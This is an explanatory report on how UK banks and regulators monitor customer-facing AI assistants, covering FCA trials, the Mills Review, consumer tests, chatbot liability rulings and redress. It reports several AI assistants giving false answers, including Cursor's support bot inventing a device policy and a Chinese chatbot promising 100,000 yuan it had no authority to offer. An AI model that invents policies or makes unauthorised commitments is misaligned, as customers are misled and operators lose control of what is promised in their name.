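The FCA announced the first cohort's uses without linking them to particular firms. In the second cohort, targeted support means recommendations for groups of customers with shared characteristics, and agentic payments are payments that an AI agent starts or completes on someone's behalf. Some firms in that cohort were testing systems less directly involved with customers, such as tools to detect money laundering.

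According to the FCA (2026), testing was due to finish by the end of 2026 and an evaluation report was due in the first quarter of 2027, so by early December the FCA had published no evaluation of either cohort. The October paper drew some of its examples from the trial.

When the evaluation appears, its findings about methods should be the most useful part. It might show that an AI judge missed a kind of error that customers later complained about, or that a firm took several weeks to notice a supplier's update. One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen. If it happens at a firm with help from the regulator's staff and a specialist company, less prepared firms probably have the same problem.

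The trial can't show how common failures are across the industry. The two cohorts contain 14 different firms, since Scottish Widows took part in both. If a random sample of that size had no serious failures, the failure rate among all firms could be as high as about 19%. These firms also weren't chosen at random, because FCA staff work only with firms that apply and are ready to use AI. Firms confident in their systems were probably more likely to apply, and all the participants knew the regulator was watching.

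### What the Mills Review recommends

A central argument of *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) is that the FCA may need evidence from many more firms, and from all of them at once. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to lead the review, which was published on 6 July 2026. It drew on 140 written submissions and considered how AI might change the sector by 2030.

Mills concludes that validating a system at one point in time often fails to deal with drift, invented answers and unexpected behaviour. Firms should keep testing in live operation, use controls to detect behaviour outside expected bounds, and show that they act on what they find. This supports the case for regular samples and replay tests, although Mills proposes no sample size or acceptable violation rate.

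The review classifies autonomy by what is left for people to do. Applied to the bank, the five roles look like this.

| Human role | Example |
|---|---|
| Operator | A member of staff uses AI to look up the rules on payment pauses |
| Collaborator | Staff and AI work out a repayment plan together |
| Consultant | AI recommends a pause and staff decide |
| Approver | AI prepares a new payment date and staff authorise it |
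| Observer | AI changes payment dates within set limits and staff watch the results |

Mills finds that the existing rules work well in the first three roles but less well in the last two. The bank's assistant mostly answers questions, but it already puts staff in the observer role when it moves a payment. Staff then make no decision that a supervisor could later ask about, so the evidence has to come from logs and outcomes.

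Firms told the review that they depended on a core group of American models and a few large cloud companies. An outage at one supplier could stop many assistants at once, which everyone would notice. A change in a shared model's behaviour is harder to detect because each firm may see only slight signs of it.

Suppose 20 banks use the same model, each has a violation rate of 0.5%, and each has people label 3,000 random conversations a month. An update raises the rate to 0.7% at every bank. On average, a bank's reviewers find 21 violations instead of 15, but a rise of that size would happen by chance about one month in six. Across the 20 banks, the total rises from 300 to 420, which would almost never happen by chance. A supervisor with all the figures could then compare these banks with others that use a different model.

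Comparing banks works only if they count violations in roughly the same way. Mills therefore wants firms to provide timely, structured data on outcomes, and suggests that smaller firms may need simpler systems and more time to adapt. The review also recommends a plan for AI incidents that affect several firms or authorities, with agreed roles and practice exercises.

Mills proposes that the FCA use its own AI agents to analyse this information. They could sort firms' submissions, test evidence against the regulator's expectations, draft further questions and look for patterns in complaints and outcomes. The agents would prepare actions for approval, but human supervisors would decide on any intervention. Mills advises against going as far as the observer role.

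The FCA has largely accepted this direction. EconoTimes reports that by October the regulator was incorporating six of the review's seven recommendations into current work. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) reports that the FCA describes itself as becoming an "agentic regulator", and Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that it intends to automate more supervisory work and intervene sooner. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026), chief executive Nikhil Rathi left difficult judgements to human specialists in a draft speech.

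Faster reading will help most where the FCA already has the evidence but lacks the staff to compare it, and less where firms' submissions are incomplete. An agent that read the bank's report in March would have found a good score on the wording check and no mention of deadlines. Mills notes that supervision today depends heavily on firms assembling evidence and answering questions, and an agent that reads the same material can't detect what that material leaves out. The FCA would also have to measure how many problems its agents miss, for example by having people examine a random sample of firms that the agents didn't flag.

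### Mystery shoppers, journalists and consumer groups

Test customers can show how a firm treats people without relying on the firm's own account. In 2012 the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, sent mystery shoppers to 231 meetings with investment advisers at six large banks and building societies. The advice was unsuitable in 11% of the meetings, and in another 15% the adviser hadn't gathered enough information to know whether it was suitable. The firms' own files might not have revealed this, because when an adviser asks too few questions, the file contains few answers to review.

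Assistants are cheaper to test than human advisers, and mystery shoppers can choose the situation most likely to cause trouble. If five shoppers had told the bank's assistant in March that they couldn't pay, there would have been about an 85% chance that at least one reply omitted the deadline. Shoppers who tried to use the advice to get a payment pause would have been the most likely to notice the omission. They would have needed real or test loan accounts, which a supervisor can arrange with a bank but a journalist usually can't.

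Outsiders have found errors that operators had missed or not disclosed. In March 2024, journalists at The Markup tested a chatbot that New York City had launched for business owners. It told them that employers could take a share of workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers, both of which were illegal. The journalists chose their questions, so their tests could not establish how often the chatbot was wrong.

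Consumer groups often test AI tools with a fixed set of questions so that the results can be compared. In November 2025 the British group Which? published a test of six general-purpose AI tools on 40 questions about subjects such as money, law and travel. Its experts gave the tools scores ranging from 55% to 71%. One question wrongly assumed that savers could put £25,000 a year into ISAs, when the limit was £20,000, and ChatGPT and Copilot both failed to correct the error. A bank could test its own assistant in the same way, with a question that wrongly assumes, for example, that a payment pause starts automatically.

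As with the benchmarks described earlier, the score depends on how difficult the questions are. Which? tested general-purpose tools, so its results can't replace a test of a bank's assistant built on one of the same models.

### Testing the route that customers use

Outsiders may also test a different system from the one people use. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the American midterm elections. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

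Part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface, which lets programmers send questions directly to a model. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. A company's public website may add a system prompt, a web search or a guardrail that the developer interface lacks, and any of these could change an answer about a polling deadline. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface, which weakens the objection. The best way to settle the matter would be to ask the same questions on both interfaces several times on the same day, and have graders assess the answers without knowing which interface produced them.

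Testing an assistant through the wrong route can also make it look better than it is. The bank's assistant left out the deadline because of an instruction in the bank's system prompt. A tester who questioned the underlying model through the supplier's developer interface would not have included that instruction, even if they had attached the bank's help pages. The replies would probably have given the deadline nearly every time, while about a third of the customers who asked for help in the bank's app were not told about it.

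## From a wrong answer to customer harm and the firm's obligations

A wrong answer doesn't always harm the customer who gets it. When the bank's assistant left out the deadline for a payment pause, about 1,000 customers didn't learn of it, but only 140 of them missed a payment without applying for the pause. The bank's obligations to its customers depend on how many it harmed and how badly, so it has to trace the effects of each kind of error.

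### From output to harm

Usually, the customer sees the wrong answer, believes it, and either acts on it or fails to do something they would otherwise have done. They lose something as a result and may not be able to recover it. The harm stops if any of these steps does not happen. For example, a customer who phones the bank to confirm that the pause is in place still has time to apply.

| Harm | Wrong output | Effect on the customer | Can the bank undo it? |
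|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Leaves out the deadline for a payment pause | Doesn't apply, and pays a late fee | Yes, by refunding the fee |
| Lost right | Gives customers a year to take a complaint to the ombudsman, when the limit is normally six months | Waits eight months | Only by agreeing to let the late complaint proceed |
| Distress | Tells a widow she must repay a loan in her late husband's name | Worries for weeks | A correction ends the worry but can't take back those weeks |
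| Exclusion | Refuses to help a customer who writes in poor English | Gives up | Partly, by offering help later |
| Privacy | Emails a loan statement to a stranger | Does nothing, and may never find out | No |

Some harms occur without the customer acting on an answer. The widow suffers as soon as she believes the answer, whether or not she pays anything. The customer whose statement went to a stranger is harmed without reading or believing anything, so the bank can't estimate privacy harm from what customers did next.

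### From 500 violations to customers harmed

Suppose the bank has 500 violations in a month, each involving a different customer. The next table estimates how many of those customers lose something. All the percentages are invented, and each applies to the customers left after the previous step.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Customers left (central) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer reads the faulty reply | 80% | 90% | 100% | 450 |
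| The fault could affect a decision or an account | 40% | 60% | 80% | 270 |
| The customer believes the reply and doesn't check elsewhere | 60% | 80% | 90% | 216 |
| They act differently because of it | 20% | 40% | 60% | 86 |
| They lose something | 30% | 50% | 70% | 43 |
| The loss remains unless the bank steps in | 40% | 60% | 80% | 26 |

The central estimate is that 43 customers are harmed a month, 26 of whom stay worse off unless the bank acts. The number harmed is 6 if every assumption takes its low value and 151 if every assumption takes its high value. The count of violations is less uncertain. The earlier margin of ±0.22 percentage points means 280 to 720 violations, which would put the central estimate between 24 and 62 customers. The bank would therefore learn more about the harm by studying how customers respond to bad answers than by counting those answers more precisely.

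The firm can sometimes measure directly how customers responded to a wrong answer. The 140 who missed a payment were 14% of the customers who weren't told the deadline. Suppose that 130 of the other 2,200 customers who asked about payment difficulty, or about 6%, also missed a payment without applying for a pause. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 60 of the 140 would have missed the payment anyway, and the omission harmed about 80. But the groups may differ, because customers who ask how to apply are more likely both to hear about the deadline and to apply in time. Customers from February, before the prompt changed, would make a useful second comparison.

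These 80 customers would not have appeared in the first estimate, because their replies passed the checks the bank had at the time.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a wrong answer from an assistant is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, using a refund form. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it would not consider requests after travel.

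Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund.

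Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page, and it relied on the terms of its tariff, the contract that governs its fares.

The tribunal treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

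On the negligence claim, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. Nobody disputed that the chatbot's statement conflicted with the airline's policy. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Because the airline did not explain why customers should check one part of its site against another, the tribunal found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable. It also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's tariff argument because the airline never supplied the relevant terms.

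The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare, including taxes and charges. The tribunal seems to have made two addition errors of C$10 each, both in the airline's favour. Its own figures for fares, charges and taxes give damages of C$670.88.

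### How far the ruling reaches

The decision does not bind other courts, even in British Columbia. One tribunal member decided the case on written submissions. Moffatt had no representative, and an employee represented the airline. The Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine remarked that small claims courts probably won't set the rules on AI and corporate liability.

The tribunal also had little evidence about the chatbot. Air Canada didn't say what kind it was, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so a language model may not have written the answer. Because the airline gave no account of its testing or monitoring, the tribunal did not have to decide how much would have been enough. A bank therefore can't use the ruling to work out whether a violation rate of 0.5% is compatible with reasonable care.

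English courts have not yet settled the matter. Wong, writing in *Counsel* magazine, considered Moffatt the only decision directly on point but argued that two UK Supreme Court cases on professional negligence suggest a duty of care would exist. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers, published a legal statement on liability for harm from AI. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the statement is non-binding guidance. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that no English authority decides whether an AI can make a statement "on behalf" of a firm.

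According to Slaughter and May, the taskforce thinks a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements on a business's website as the business's own. It suggests judging negligence by whether the firm made careless decisions in design, testing and deployment, not just by the output. A bank's chatbot could therefore give a wrong answer without the bank having been negligent, but the bank would need records to show what it had done to prevent the error.

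American lawyers may reach a similar result through agency law. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* explains apparent authority, which binds a business by what it led customers to believe its agent could do. A branded chat window used for official customer service could create that belief, even if the system prompt forbids the promise the assistant made.

### Rulings since Moffatt

A German court considered more of the arguments. In April 2025 a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, answered a question about the company's two managing directors, doctors known from television as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. It called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery and, in later replies, in two fields that have no specialist title. Neither doctor had completed specialist training. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional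 Court of Hamm ruled against the company. The association has published the judgment.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers were not the company's conduct. The court replied that the company had decided to run the chatbot and could control how it communicated. As proof, it noted that Aesthetify had switched the chatbot off as soon as it received the complaint, then added a prompt instruction on specialist titles and a filter that suppressed the German word for "specialist".

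The company also said it couldn't have foreseen the error, because its outside developer had trained the chatbot only on the company's own texts, which were correct. The court held that unforeseeability was not a defence to this kind of claim, and that the error was foreseeable. People considering cosmetic treatment obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and a careful company would have made sure before launch that the chatbot answered this correctly. The company was also responsible for its developer.

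Aesthetify finally argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes and check what it says. The court found no evidence of this and thought many consumers trust computer-generated answers more, because they regard machines as less error-prone than people. It added that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot it expected customers to distrust. The court cited no research for its view of consumers, and trust in an assistant probably varies a good deal with the subject and the customer.

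The judgment orders the company to pay €260 in warning costs and to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Because the case concerns unfair competition, nobody had to show that a customer lost money. The court did not consider leading questions designed to provoke a false answer. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so the ruling was not final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) sees the case as one of two early signs that judges will hold chatbot statements to the same standards as fixed website text.

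Other German courts have ruled against companies whose AI serves the general public. A Hamburg court held the operator of Grok liable for a false claim about an association's funding (OECD, *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, 2026). In June 2026 a court found Google responsible for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves (Schneier and Sanders, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, 2026). The judges observed that the summaries would lose much of their usefulness if people had to verify every statement (Tech Newsday, *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*). Google said this ruling was not final either.

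A Chinese court reached the opposite conclusion. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When he challenged the answer, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. Sixth Tone reports that Liang claimed nearly 10,000 yuan from the developer and that the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the claim, holding that the AI had no legal standing of its own. Its promise therefore did not bind the company.

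The developer also succeeded because it had used accuracy measures common in the industry and had warned users that answers might be wrong, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). Gowling WLG describes the court's approach as fault-based and reports that the judgment is final. That approach would probably help a bank less than it helped the developer, because a bank can verify what its assistant says about its own late fee, while no company can verify everything a general chatbot might say about the world's universities.

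Lucia Dorian of Pinsent Masons expects courts, at least at first, to place the risk on the companies that use AI, particularly when the other party is a consumer. The German and Canadian rulings fit that prediction.

### Three incidents and the checks that would have found them

The Markup's journalists found that New York City's chatbot for business owners gave illegal advice about tips and housing vouchers. The chatbot also told businesses they could refuse cash, although city law has required most shops and restaurants to accept it since 2020. The city could have found these errors by testing the chatbot, before launch and after every change, on a fixed set of questions whose answers its lawyers had settled. Monitoring customers' behaviour would have been much less effective, because a business owner who believes bad legal advice has no reason to complain until a worker, tenant or inspector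 objects.

In April 2025 Cursor, a programming tool, was logging users out when they switched between computers. When some of them emailed support, an AI assistant signing itself "Sam" replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed, and the logouts came from a fault in a security update. Some users cancelled their subscriptions before a co-founder publicly corrected the answer. The company apologised and began labelling AI replies to support emails.

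A check against source documents should have stopped the reply, since no document could support a policy that didn't exist. If that check had failed, a daily count of messages by subject would have shown a jump in questions about logouts just after the update. Transcript review alone might not have helped, because a reviewer who didn't know the device rules would have seen only a polite, clear and plausible answer.

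The third case, from June 2026, did not involve a court. A Canadian BMW dealer's chatbot negotiated to buy back a customer's car and offered C$27,162.79, which was the amount the customer owed on it, not what the dealer was willing to pay. The Drive reports that the sales manager blamed the error on an employee's miscommunication, and that the dealer reinstated the offer after CBC News contacted it.

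A fixed rule could have compared the offer with an approved valuation before the message went out. The valuation would have had to come from a separate record, because checking the offer against the figure the employee had miscommunicated would not have caught the mistake.

### Containing the fault and finding everyone affected

Under the FCA's *PRIN 2A.2 Cross-cutting obligations*, a UK financial firm must act if it learns from complaints, its "internal monitoring" or any other source that it has caused customers foreseeable harm. It must take appropriate action even if nobody has complained, including redress (payment or another remedy for the harm) where appropriate. *PRIN 2A.10 Redress or other appropriate action* requires the firm to investigate, assess the harm fairly and promptly, offer any redress it considers appropriate, and tell the customer what happened and that they may complain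 if they disagree.

The bank should first stop the harm, which it can often do before it knows the cause. On the day reviewers found the deadline missing from 32% of replies, the bank could have used ordinary code to add a sentence about the deadline to every reply that mentioned a payment pause. Where a fixed sentence isn't enough, it can send all questions on the subject to staff. It should also save the current prompt, documents and logs, and suspend any scheduled deletion, because the repair will change the system investigators need to examine.

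Next, the firm has to find the affected customers. The FCA's guidance *Good and Poor Practice on identifying and rectifying harm* (March 2026) gives examples of firms that included too few. One included only current customers, although the fault had also affected former ones. Another compensated people who had complained but did not try to find the rest. A third excluded anyone owed less than £250 without considering how much the money mattered to them. In a better example, an insurer first included only customers affected since the day it noticed an error, then traced the error back to its start and included everyone affected since then.

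The bank's search relied partly on an AI judge, which is riskier for redress than for estimating a rate. If the judge catches 90% of replies that lack the deadline, it missed about 16 customers in the same position as the 140 it found. Those 16 would be among the 130 customers who missed a payment without applying and whose replies the judge had passed. Staff could read all 130 conversations in about 11 hours. Checking only customers who missed a payment takes less time than rereading all 3,200 conversations, although it would miss anyone who paid on time by borrowing elsewhere.

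The bank must then establish the cause, as it did when it traced the omission to the 80-word limit.

### Correcting and compensating

In the FCA's examples, redress returns customers to the position they would have been in without the error. For most of the bank's customers, this means refunding the late fee and having the credit reference agencies correct the missed-payment mark, which would otherwise stay on file for six years. The bank should also offer a pause to anyone still in difficulty. The FCA suggests considering distress and inconvenience as well, which matter more for someone who has just lost a job.

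Only about 80 of the 140 customers were worse off because of the omission, but the comparison between groups can't show which ones. Staff can rule out some by checking each account, such as customers who had told the bank they didn't want a pause. If the records don't show whether a customer was worse off, the bank should probably refund the fee. Refunding all 140 fees at £12 each would cost £1,680, probably less than a long dispute over who should get a refund.

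Some customers don't notice a letter or can't deal with it, so the FCA expects an opt-out scheme, which includes customers unless they decline, to reach more people than an opt-in scheme, which pays only those who respond. The bank could refund the fees automatically and then invite customers to report losses it can't see, such as interest on an emergency loan.

Some errors don't need a redress exercise. The FCA describes an insurer whose system charged a few customers slightly wrong prices for one day. The insurer fixed the fault, told those customers and invited them to complain if they wished. The FCA considered this response good practice.

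If a customer does complain, the bank must respond within a set time. The FCA's *Redress Reforms Instrument 2026* (2026) includes the definition of a complaint, which covers any spoken or written expression of dissatisfaction, justified or not, that alleges financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. "You said I had a pause and now I've been charged" is enough, even if the customer types it to the assistant. The bank must acknowledge the complaint promptly. It usually has eight weeks to respond, but only 15 business days if the complaint is about payment services (35 in exceptional circumstances). An assistant that apologises without recording the complaint can therefore cause a second breach.

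A&O Shearman's *UK FOS policy statement on modernising the redress system* (2026) reports a rule change to clarify that the Financial Ombudsman Service bases decisions on the standards that applied at the time of the act or omission. The change took effect on 1 October, according to TLT's *FOS confirms major overhaul of the complaints process* (2026). If the customer goes to the ombudsman, the bank should therefore be able to show which policy, rules and guidance were in force on the day its assistant replied.

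### Telling the regulator

Since June 2026 the FCA's guidance has given figures for when a firm should report a problem. A firm should notify the FCA of circumstances that it considers may lead to any of the following:

| Circumstance | Guidance | Missing-deadline case |
|---|---|---|
| Many customers affected | At least 40% of a product's customers | No |
| Large redress bill | £10 million, or half the product's annual revenue | No |
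| Threat to the firm's finances | Redress that harms its capital or solvency | No |
| Unusually many complaints | A rise since the last report to the FCA, for the firm's size, that suggests a recurring problem | Possibly |
| Large individual losses | More than £10,000 each for two or more consumers | No, unless a customer lost a mortgage or similar |

The list is not exhaustive. The March guidance adds that a firm's general duty to be open with the regulator probably includes reporting a systemic problem, or a failure to prevent foreseeable harm, for which the firm has decided to offer redress. The 140 customers fall well short of the numerical thresholds, but the bank has found a systemic fault and is compensating customers for it, so it should probably tell the FCA.

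Privacy breaches fall under a separate rule with a shorter deadline. If the assistant emails a customer's loan statement to a stranger, the bank normally has 72 hours from becoming aware of it to notify the Information Commissioner's Office, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the bank must also tell the customer without undue delay.

### Proving that the repair worked

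Removing the 80-word limit fixed the known cause, but the bank still has to check the result. It can replay the 500 customer messages, then have people read 300 new conversations about payment difficulty. Before the fault, 4% of replies about payment difficulty lacked the deadline, so about 12 replies without it in the new sample would mean the assistant was back to normal.

A 4% omission rate is still too high, because at about 460 such conversations a week, about 18 customers are not told the deadline. Having code add the sentence would remove nearly all of these omissions, so the bank should keep doing so. After the next payment dates, it should check whether fewer customers who showed interest in a pause missed a payment without applying.

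A repair can also introduce new errors. Aesthetify's filter suppressed the word "specialist", but the company had also employed doctors who did hold specialist titles. The filter could therefore block true answers about those doctors and still let through a false claim worded differently. Tests should include both true answers that use the blocked word and false claims that avoid it.

The firm also needs to check its redress. The FCA advises firms to record how many customers they contacted, how many replied, whom they excluded and why, and how much they paid. In one of its examples, a customer challenged the firm's decision with new evidence. The firm realised that the evidence applied to other customers and reconsidered their awards.

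### Dividing the cost with the supplier

The customer has a contract with the bank but usually not with the company that supplied the model, so the bank compensates the customer first and then tries to recover the cost. Contract is generally the main way to divide losses along an AI supply chain, according to the taskforce's statement, which Whittaker summarises in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

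Three kinds of clause matter most. A warranty is a promise about the system, such as that the supplier will not change the model without notice. An indemnity is a promise to cover particular losses, and a cap limits the total the supplier must pay. Suppose a supplier's unannounced update causes £300,000 in redress and review costs, and the contract caps its liability at £100,000. Even if the bank proves its case, it bears £200,000. If the contract contains no promise about updates, the bank may recover nothing. It would also have no claim over the missing deadline, since its own engineer wrote the instruction.

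Without a suitable contract, the bank would have to base its claim on negligence. The taskforce considers the developer of a narrowly targeted application a more likely defendant than the developer of a general-purpose model, who is unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable uses. A company that sells assistants to banks can foresee questions about late fees more easily than the developer of the underlying model can.

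Shoosmiths calls the contracts the most important legal framework for AI losses in most commercial settings. The bank also needs them to secure evidence because, as Enyo Law points out, no single company can see the whole supply chain. The contracts should require notice of model changes, exact version numbers, access to logs and help with investigations. An indemnity is of limited use if the bank can't show which version gave the wrong answer.

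The bank still owes its customers the same duties. Under the Consumer Duty, a firm can cause foreseeable harm even when another firm in the distribution chain contributed to it. If the other firm was solely or jointly at fault, the bank must promptly notify that firm.

### Whether monitoring creates liability

Some firms may worry that monitoring makes their legal position worse, and the worry has some basis. A bank that never reads its conversations has no report of 500 violations for a claimant to obtain. The Consumer Duty's redress rule applies once a firm "identifies" harm. Deceit, which is harder to prove than negligence, requires that the firm knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. In the Aesthetify case, the court used the company's prompt repair as evidence that it had been in control all along.

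Not knowing about the errors didn't protect Air Canada or Aesthetify. The tribunal found Air Canada negligent without finding that anyone there knew about the chatbot's answer before Moffatt complained, and Aesthetify lost even though it learned of the error only from the consumer association. A UK bank that didn't look for such errors would breach its duty to monitor outcomes, and its senior managers would have no evidence that they had taken reasonable steps. If the bank deliberately avoided finding out, it might also struggle to deny that it had been reckless.

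Records can help a defendant. The developer in Hangzhou won partly because it could show what it had done to improve accuracy, while Air Canada produced no evidence that it had taken any care. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce expects English courts to adapt existing doctrines by analogy. Enyo Law lists audit logs and testing documents among the evidence parties may need.

Monitoring also reduces harm. The missing deadline affected about 20 customers a week, so finding it after two weeks instead of seven would have left about 40 cases to examine instead of 140.

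The main danger is knowing about a fault and not fixing it. If the bank had learned of the missing deadline from a report in week two and done nothing, the next 100 customers would have had a much stronger case against it than the first 40. A bank that starts monitoring therefore needs enough staff to deal with the faults it finds, and someone with the authority to switch the assistant off.
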